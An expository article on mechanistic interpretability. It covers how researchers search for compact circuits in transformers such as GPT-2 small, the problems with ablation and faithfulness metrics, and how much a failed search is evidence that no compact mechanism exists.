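# Stopping rules and evidence of absence in the search for compact mechanisms in AI models

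## How researchers look for a mechanism inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's weights, and the developers rarely know what procedure those weights carry out. A researcher starts from a behaviour, meaning a pattern in the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs, with a stated measure of success. The researcher then looks for the mechanism, which is the internal computation that produces the behaviour, described as parts and how they act on each other. Researchers usually hope to find a compact mechanism, one that is small by a stated measure and that a person can read and use to predict the model. Many searches end without one. What researchers can conclude from such a search depends a good deal on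 which prompts they used, how they divided the model, and how they switched parts of it off.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of these searches take place in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The layers read from it and write to it, but it does no processing itself.

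Two kinds of component read from and write to each token's stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier token (how strongly it "attends" to that token) and copies information from there into the current token's stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of neurons and work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

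Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and twelve MLP layers. These components all read from and write to one shared stream, so each can influence every later one, which gives roughly 32,000 connections. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers say is responsible for a behaviour.

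### A behaviour and its paired prompts

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the workflow that earlier circuit studies had followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, and decide what units to divide the model into. Then they intervene repeatedly to remove the parts the behaviour does not need, and try to explain what the remaining parts do.

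The best-known case is indirect object identification, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task partly because a short procedure solves it: list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Their metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

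Each prompt also needs a partner that lacks the pattern the behaviour depends on. Wang and colleagues used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the shop, Susan gave a drink to". The choice of partner matters because an intervention can only reveal components that handle the difference between the two prompts. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) re-examined the same circuit with another way of replacing the names. With that replacement, a standard score of each head's importance would leave four heads of the published circuit out of the top 26, including one that ranks second with the original partner prompts.

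Wang and colleagues used attention heads at particular token positions as their units and left the MLP layers running throughout. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out every MLP layer after the first destroyed the behaviour. The published circuit therefore explains only the attention heads' part of the computation.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a head matters by ablation, which means removing the head's contribution and measuring how the logit difference changes. The simplest form replaces the head's output with zeros, but this can disrupt later layers that rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that zeros typically take a network outside its normal range. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and instead substituted the head's mean output over three-name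 prompts from the same template. The mean keeps what those prompts have in common (the grammar, the fact that a name comes next) and discards what varies among them.

Activation patching takes the replacement value from another prompt. The researcher runs the model on the three-name sentence and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Mary-and-John sentence and overwrites one head's output with the saved one. If the logit difference collapses, the behaviour depended on information in that head's output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising. In denoising, the researcher instead puts a value from the Mary-and-John run into a run on the three-name sentence, to test whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour.

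Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a later component needs the outputs of both heads A and B. Noising either head breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either head is enough, noising one changes nothing because the other still provides what the component needs, so only denoising identifies them. Real models contain such backup heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the answer to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the compensation is usually partial, so a head with a backup tends to look less important than it is but still shows some effect.

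The replacement value also helps determine which circuit counts as correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true mechanism is known. One of its connections carries information about token positions, which is the same in every prompt. Patching from another prompt therefore leaves that information intact and makes the connection look dispensable, whereas zeroing destroys it and makes the connection look essential. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms that patched from other prompts, but judged them against a reference circuit that assumed zeroing, and the algorithms fell short. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the patching method, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

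### From 32,000 connections to 26 heads

Wang and colleagues pruned by hand, working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a finer variant of patching that changes what one head sends to one chosen target and holds the other heads fixed. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that influenced those, and so on. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

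| Class | Heads | Role in the Mary-and-John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers away from "John" |
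| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are out of action |

Labels like these are hypotheses, and each needs its own evidence. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against under 20 per cent for an average head. They also used the circuit to predict that, if the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating Mary's name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability from 0.7 to 23 per cent. With an added sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent.

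Finding a circuit by hand took a great deal of skilled labour, and Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the full graph and works through the components from the output back to the input. At each connection, it substitutes the value from the corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence grows by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the connection. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. On a task about completing dates, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

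Testing connections one at a time is slow, so later methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients, or treat the choice of connections as a single optimisation problem. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applied the optimisation approach to models of up to 13 billion parameters. Researchers still have to decide how much of the effect a circuit must reproduce. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers enlarged the circuit step by step and kept the smallest one that reproduced at least 85 per cent of the effect. The reported size of a circuit depends on this threshold. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, for a conventionally trained model on the Mary-and-John task, recovering the last 10 to 15 per cent takes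 a much larger circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a finished circuit. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the average when they ablate everything outside the circuit C.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Here the gap between the model's performance and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's performance.

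A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses. A faithful circuit can be incomplete. If a model contains two identical circuits and either suffices, one alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism. To test for completeness, researchers remove the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model. The gap |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K inside the circuit. With 26 heads there are too many sets to try, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but the circuit failed under a greedy search for the worst case, which found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect.

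A circuit meets the minimality criterion if, for each head, there is some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. All 26 heads met this criterion, some with an effect of only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference. In the plainer sense of the term, a minimal circuit is a faithful circuit that would lose its faithfulness if any part were removed, but it need not be the smallest faithful circuit. Wang and colleagues also tried a 13-head version, which had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than that of the full 26-head circuit, but did much worse on completeness. Heimersheim and Nanda say that circuit studies typically don't claim to have found the smallest set.

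Faithfulness is the one of the three that most automated searches optimise, but it is less reliable than a single percentage suggests. Miller and colleagues re-scored the 26-head circuit by ablating connections instead of whole heads and got a median well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely around the average. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares 1,680 circuits from four search methods on fourteen tasks. It finds cases where the worse of two circuits of equal size from the same method scores higher on faithfulness, so a search can find the better circuit and still discard it.

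Some studies add controls that are easy to run. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) checks that ablating the circuit from the full model destroys the behaviour, and that a random set of connections of the same size does not reproduce it. A circuit that passes these checks may still not be the only one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated searches can return different circuits for the same behaviour.

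### Why researchers changed their units

The methods described so far take their list of parts from the model's architecture. Earlier work on image models did the same with neurons, but found that some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no apparent connection. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, so it can't be interpreted on its own. Attention heads have the same problem, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

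A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Each concept gets a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular blend of neurons. The directions are only nearly at right angles, so one active concept looks faintly like several others. The benefit of storing more concepts outweighs this interference when concepts are rarely active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

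If concepts are overlapping directions, researchers can look for those directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both the error in rebuilding the original activation and the total strength of the features in use, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, rewrote a layer of 512 neurons this way, concentrating on a dictionary of 4,096 features, and argue that the typical feature is far easier to interpret than a neuron. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested such features on the Mary-and-John task. To shift the model's answer to a different name by a given amount, they had to patch fewer features than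 principal components, the directions that a standard statistical decomposition gives. The rebuilding is never exact, and in their results the sparser dictionaries lost more, so some of the model's computation stays outside the features. The case against neurons also remains unsettled, as researchers reopened it in 2026.

### When the search finds nothing

A search has failed when no circuit is both faithful and small enough to read. When a hypothesis fails its tests, Sharkey and colleagues recommend that researchers improve either the way they divided the model or their account of what the parts do. This is sensible advice for researchers who plan to keep looking, but it rests on the assumption that there is a mechanism to find.

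The failure could have three explanations. A compact mechanism may exist in the units the researchers chose, but they missed it, perhaps because a backup head compensated for the one they ablated or because their paired prompts held constant what the heads were tracking. A compact mechanism may exist only in other units, as when a few features produce the behaviour but each is spread across hundreds of neurons. Or the model may have no compact mechanism for this behaviour, and produce it through many small contributions that no choice of units would reduce to a few.

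## What is denied when a mechanism is said not to exist

The claim that a model has no compact mechanism for a behaviour rules out every explanation of a certain kind, including those that nobody has tried. Readers can assess the claim only if they know which explanations count, how small they must be and how closely they must match the model. However, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

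### The absence claim in full

Written out, the absence claim is: for behaviour B on inputs D, no explanation in units U, of size at most k, reproduces the model within error e. In symbols, if 𝓔(U) is the set of explanations that one can build from the units U, and M is the model, then

no E in 𝓔(U) has both size(E) ≤ k and error(E, M; D) ≤ e.

Whether the Mary-and-John circuit passes depends on what e covers. Even the 13-head version meets a tight limit if e covers only the average logit difference, but the full 26-head circuit fails if the circuit and the model must also agree after researchers remove the same heads from both.

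The other limits matter just as much. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each entry is the number of parts in the smallest explanation that reproduces a given share of some behaviour.

| Share reproduced | Attention heads, one sentence template | Attention heads, varied text | Learned features, one sentence template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 30 | 12 |
| 85% | 20 | 70 | 25 |
| 95% | 60 | 110 | 40 |
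| 99% | 105 | 135 | 300 |

Suppose that "compact" means at most 50 parts. On one template, a circuit of 20 heads meets an 85 per cent threshold, so a compact mechanism exists. No compact mechanism exists at 95 per cent unless the limit rises to 60, or at 85 per cent on varied text, where the smallest circuit has 70 heads. If the parts are features instead of heads, 40 are enough for the 95 per cent threshold, but the 99 per cent threshold becomes much harder to meet because features never rebuild a model's activations exactly. Real curves can also steepen towards the end, as the curve for the Mary-and-John task does.

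Some absence claims imply others. If no explanation with up to 100 heads is adequate, then none with up to 50 is, and if none comes within 20 per cent of the model, none comes within 5 per cent. A claim about one class of units also covers every narrower class inside it. Absence claims are therefore strongest when their limits are generous, and a researcher who sets a low k and a tight e can be right about absence but learn little. Whether a claim extends to more inputs depends on how error is measured. If e limits the worst-case error over D, a mechanism that is missing for D is also missing for any larger set that contains D. If e limits the average error, as in most circuit studies, a mechanism that is missing for D may exist for a larger set, because the extra inputs may be easy ones that bring the average back within the limit.

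In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". They add that one must also choose the metric that defines precision. The right choice depends on the use, since guarantees about a safety-critical system require a closer match than rough steering does.

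### Three kinds of absence

A compact mechanism has to be both small and readable, so the claim that a model lacks one can mean different things, which need different evidence. It can mean that the model has no small circuit in the units the researchers used, that it has none in any reasonable units, or that it has a small circuit that people cannot read.

Absence in the chosen units is the most modest of these claims, and the only one that a single search can address directly. It leaves open whether the units were right. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat the unit of analysis as a hypothesis and test it. In an example they take from neuroscience, researchers studying the prefrontal cortex excluded every neuron that was selective on its own, and could still read the variables of a task from the combined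 activity of the remaining neurons. A search for selective neurons among those that remained would have found none, although the information was there.

The claim that no mechanism exists in any reasonable units is much bigger, because it covers decompositions nobody has invented yet. It also covers higher-level explanations, such as an algorithm that different components could carry out. Hu and colleagues recommend testing neighbouring levels. If a single unit seems to matter, they suggest checking whether the population functions without it, and if a population-level pattern seems to matter, whether a few neurons are enough. They don't ask for an exhaustive search over levels. That is reasonable for someone who has found a mechanism and wants to know whether it is described at the right level, but for someone who has found nothing, failures at two or three levels leave most of the claim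 untested.

A small circuit that nobody can understand is a different case. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding a minimal part of the network that is responsible for a behaviour from explaining each piece of that part in terms people can understand. The first phase can succeed even if the second fails. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this might happen because a model's concepts may only partly overlap with human ones. People could learn some of the remaining concepts with effort, but others might be "alien concepts" that the model relies on but no explanation can convey.

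It is unknown whether such concepts are common. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *explanatory optimism* as the conjecture that people can understand everything important about how a suitable class of intelligent systems behaves, or, in the weaker version, most of it. They consider the weaker version a precondition for the whole field but offer no argument that it is true. The kind of absence matters in practice because engineers could still monitor or ablate a small circuit that they cannot read, but they have no such target if the behaviour comes from thousands of small contributions.

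### Why the candidates need a boundary

The strongest absence claim, that a mechanism does not exist in any units whatsoever, is false for almost every model. This result comes from work on causal abstraction, a formal method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher pairs each variable in the algorithm with part of the network's hidden state, changes both in corresponding ways, and checks whether the outputs still agree.

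That part of the hidden state can be a set of coordinates produced by a reversible translation map, rather than a set of neurons. The researcher uses the map to translate the state into new coordinates, overwrites some of them with their values from another input, translates the state back, and lets the network finish. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm would give.

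Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there is no limit on the translation map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. They make five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs lead to the same hidden state, at any layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
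- The network's neurons can be grouped to fit the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The argument depends mainly on the second and third of these. Since each hidden state identifies its input, a sufficiently elaborate map can compute the correct value of any variable in the algorithm. Since every output is reachable, the map can also supply a hidden state that produces the required output. The match then results from computation in the map and is not evidence of how the network works.

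Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task at all. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a version of the Mary-and-John task, using sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had a single inner variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible neural network as the translation map, the match was perfect for untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and during training it roughly followed that model's performance on the task.

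The map's accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. Testing on inputs that the map has not seen is therefore a useful safeguard, and anyone claiming absence should say whether D includes such inputs. But the theorem still holds, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy, which they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

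Most researchers avoid it by allowing only linear maps. The evidence for this restriction is decent but incomplete. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found this in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues read the wider literature as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If they are right, a search restricted to linear maps could miss a mechanism just because its variables are encoded non-linearly, so the restriction belongs in the statement of U.

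Other trivial explanations need no translation. The whole model is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that one could call it a single component and consider the work finished. The paper also describes a lookup table that has a separate component for each input, which produces exactly the model's output on that input and is used on no other. Someone could build this table without looking inside the model. If size means the number of components in use, both explanations have size one on any given input.

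### Counting parts and counting bits

Circuit studies usually count nodes, such as attention heads, or edges, the connections between them. The two counts can rank circuits differently. A circuit of 10 heads that each feed every later one has 45 edges, while a chain of 30 heads has 29. Neither count reflects what is inside a head. Naming 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes about 95 bits, but those 26 contain roughly five million weights, and a reader with only the list still has to find out what the heads do.

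Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation. Conciseness is its description length, the number of bits needed to state it given what the reader already knows. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. They regard parsimony as unreliable because it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and because a complicated entity counts the same as a simple one.

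Description length handles the trivial cases better. Describing the whole model takes as many bits as its weights, and the lookup table grows with every input. The translation map can be counted too, so a match that relies on an elaborate map has a longer description. Sutter and colleagues mention a precedent in the debate over probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a model's hidden states. Some researchers proposed measuring a probe's description length, but researchers never agreed on how much complexity to allow.

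Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make description length the objective of the search. They start from the minimum description length principle, which favours the theory that gives the shortest total message:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour from it.

Since the model is fully known, they see no need to trade mismatch against complexity. They set a limit on the mismatch and look for the least complex explanation within it. If size is measured in bits, an absence claim then means that even this explanation is longer than k bits.

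They split the complexity of an explanation into two parts. Representation complexity is how much it takes to describe the components and their wiring. Interpretation complexity is how much it takes to relate those components to ideas a person already has. A new decomposition is an improvement only if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity. The split corresponds to the difference between a circuit that is not small and a circuit that nobody can read. Only representation complexity is easy to measure, because interpretation complexity depends on the reader.

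Gauderis and colleagues also argue that the absence of any successful compression indicates that the components have no simpler interpretation. This depends on the coding scheme giving shorter descriptions to structures that people find easier to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. It also depends on there being no shorter description, which an optimiser's failure to find one does not establish. The total they compute is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible explanation, so a low total proves that a short explanation exists, but one may still exist when the total is high.

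Parameter decomposition applies the same idea to a model's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrite each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A second network learns to estimate which subcomponents the model needs at each token. Training reduces the number of needed subcomponents while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is wholly or partly ablated. An adversarial search supplies some of the most damaging combinations. This rules out the lookup table, because subcomponents invented for other inputs would disturb the output whenever they were left on.

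The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 9,972 subcomponents in use, the model needed an average of 205 at each token, about 2 per cent. The subcomponents in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so a search that treated each head as a unit would have split them up. But when the researchers kept only the subcomponents marked as needed, the model predicted text only about as well as it had after 12 per cent of its training compute. A longer adversarial search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose ablation changed the output drastically.

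The question of size arose again when Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers with a few active features. One feature may write to several layers, while one subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so no single count was fair to both methods. They therefore tried three: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP layer, and total active parameters. Their method gave the better trade-off between size and accuracy on all three, but this advantage was no longer consistent when they trained the methods on matching objectives.

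Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that the quantity they minimise, the length of a description of the parameters involved, is "merely a proxy measure" for their goal. They want a short description of the computation, meaning what the model does to its input step by step. Even a handful of subcomponents can interact in complicated ways at the neurons, where the computation is non-linear. A subcomponent can also be simple as a matrix and still take part in two unrelated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent's role seemed to depend on whether its input was positive or negative. They say that the field has no principled general measure of how simple a component's computation is. Until it has one, a failure to find a short description in parameters is weak evidence that the computation has no short description.

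### What an explanation has to do

A short description can also fail to explain anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. They hold that a mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist inside the network, trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

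The requirement to trace the steps makes e stricter. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and the percentages in circuit studies measure this. It is explanatorily faithful, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. A behaviour could therefore have a compact explanation that reproduces the model's outputs but none that also matches its steps.

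For choosing between explanations that meet these conditions, *Evaluating Explanations* adds the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the data, minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. Without a penalty for complexity, a researcher could keep defending a failing hypothesis by adding an exception for each new counterexample. A good explanation should also predict data that the researcher did not have when writing it.

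Hu and colleagues are concerned that ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does, since different accounts of its role may predict the same effect. Researchers still have to work out what operation each component performs and how the operations depend on one another. A search that returns 20 important heads and no account of what they do has found a small circuit but not yet a mechanism in this fuller sense. It would be wrong to report that result as a success or an absence without saying whether the search was for a circuit or a mechanism.

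Philosophers of science generally define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised in a way that produces a phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on this tradition to question the idea that a network has one correct decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the mechanistic one. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and intervene.

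Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the more realist view that the internal structure of a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can match more or less closely. If they are right, there is a fact about whether that structure is compact, even if nobody has found the right units. If Williams and colleagues are right, "any reasonable units" has no fixed meaning until someone states the explanation's purpose. A researcher who wants to detect deception and one who wants to understand how a model generalises could then reach opposite conclusions about the same model without contradicting each other.

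## How much a failed search proves

Once researchers have defined what an absence claim covers and searched without success, they should be less confident that a compact mechanism exists. How much less depends mainly on how likely the search was to find one if it existed.

### From a failed search to a probability

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a compact mechanism exists within the stated limits. Let s be the sensitivity of the search, the probability that it finds such a mechanism if there is one. Suppose for now that the search never reports a mechanism that isn't there. A failure can then come about in two ways. Either a mechanism exists and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − s), or no mechanism exists, which has probability 1 − p. Together these make 1 − ps, so the probability that a mechanism exists after a failure is

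P(exists | failure) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of p = 0.7 that a compact mechanism exists. If the search finds half of all compact mechanisms (s = 0.5), a failure lowers that probability to 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. If it finds nine out of ten (s = 0.9), a failure lowers it to 0.07/0.37, or about 0.19. Lowering it to 0.05 requires a sensitivity of about 0.98.

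Real searches also produce false finds. Let f be the false-positive rate, the probability that the search reports a compact mechanism when there is none. The formula becomes

P(exists | failure) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

A failed search is weaker evidence of absence if the search often reports mechanisms in models that have none, because it then fails less often in those models. Suppose the probability that a mechanism exists is p = 0.7 before the search, and the search reports a mechanism in a fraction s = 0.9 of the models that have one. Let f be the fraction of models without a mechanism in which it also reports one. A failure lowers the probability to 0.19 if f = 0, but only to 0.32 if f = 0.5. If f equals s, a failure is no evidence of absence, and the probability stays at 0.7.

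A search's sensitivity, s, depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a search over attention heads finds 95 per cent of the compact circuits made of heads, but only half of all compact mechanisms take that form. For the claim that no compact circuit of heads exists, s is 0.95, and a failed search lowers the probability that one exists from 0.7 to 0.10. For the claim that no compact mechanism exists in any reasonable units, s is 0.475, and the same failure lowers the probability that one exists from 0.7 to only 0.55.

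Ruling out one guess about the mechanism is even weaker evidence of absence. If a particular algorithm accounts for 0.1 of the original 0.7 probability, ruling it out with certainty lowers the 0.7 only to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

A failed search is evidence that no mechanism exists if the search is more likely to report a mechanism when there is one (probability s) than when there is none (probability f). Scientists often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but taken literally, this is wrong for any such search. By the law of likelihood, a principle from the philosophy of statistics, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. A search fails with probability 1 − f if there is no mechanism and 1 − s if there is one, so failure favours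 absence whenever s is greater than f.

However, the ratio can be very close to 1. If two living species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, organisms intermediate between them must once have existed, and a fossil of such an organism would be good evidence of the shared ancestor. Not finding one is very weak evidence against a shared ancestor, because few organisms become fossils and palaeontologists find only some of those. The search would probably have failed either way. The slogan is better read as a warning that such evidence is often slight.

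Under a separate rule, the principle of total evidence, researchers should use the fullest description of what they observed. "The search failed" omits details such as how close the search came to the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 heads, and two searches fail to meet it. One ends with an adequate circuit of 52 heads, and the other can't get below 140 of the model's 144. Search algorithms often keep a few unnecessary parts, so the first result could well be more likely if an adequate circuit of 50 heads exists than if none does. It might then be evidence for a compact mechanism.

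The same problem arises in medical trials. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned that readers take a "not significant" result (by convention, a P value above 5 per cent) to show that a treatment makes no difference, when the trial may have had too few patients to detect one. The relevant quantity is the trial's power, the probability of a significant result if the treatment has an effect of a given size. Power is therefore sensitivity to effects of that size, and a trial with high power for large effects can have very little for small ones.

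Some null results are much stronger evidence of absence than others. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* started from the 207 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015. The abstracts of 45 articles claimed no effect, or no significant effect, on a main outcome. The researchers re-analysed 43 such claims and found that the evidence for absence was strong on the whole but varied widely.

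One way to grade a null result is the Bayes factor, the probability of the data if the effect exists divided by its probability if the effect doesn't. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* treats a factor below 1/3 as evidence of absence and a factor near 1 as absence of evidence. If a circuit search never produces false finds, the factor for a failed search is 1 − s, where s is the search's sensitivity, or its probability of finding a circuit that exists. The sensitivity must therefore be above two-thirds for the failure to count as evidence of absence. The conclusion also depends on the prior. A researcher who gave the circuit a 0.7 probability of existing before the search would still give it 0.44 after a failed search that only just reached the threshold.

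Not everyone accepts that probability is the right framework. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, points out that palaeogeologists argue from missing evidence even when they hardly expected to find any. In Brewer's view, these arguments are useful because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. In circuit research, a failed search can likewise prompt researchers to check the ablation method or the units. This is a good reason to take absence as a working assumption, but it doesn't make absence any more probable.

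### Measuring sensitivity with known mechanisms

Researchers can't estimate a search's sensitivity from its failure alone. They need positive controls, which are cases where they know a mechanism is present and can count how often the search finds it.

Researchers can obtain test cases with known mechanisms in several ways. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the program is the mechanism. InterpBench contains transformers trained to follow known circuits, which makes their weights more like an ordinary model's than Tracr's are. Researchers can also train one model to solve two tasks in different ways and check whether their methods detect the difference. Even a known mechanism doesn't guarantee a clear score, because the correct circuit can depend on the kind of ablation, as it did in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer.

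The number of controls limits the sensitivity they can support. *Missing data as data* describes the rule of three: if an event never occurs in n cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. A search that finds all of 30 planted mechanisms could therefore still have a miss rate of up to about 10 per cent. To support the sensitivity of 0.98 that the researcher above needed, a search would have to find all of about 150.

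Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted from prompts with rarer words and from prompts with more common words differ in structure but work almost equally well on each other's prompts. They concluded that there was no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms. Because this is a null result, they needed to know whether their tests could have detected separate mechanisms.

The control used ten small transformers trained on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and output the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could therefore have different right answers.

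Seven of the ten models learned both rules. The researchers then tested whether the rules relied on different components, without using their circuit search. In six of the seven, ablating all attention heads in the last three of four layers damaged the copying rule and spared the memorised one, while ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

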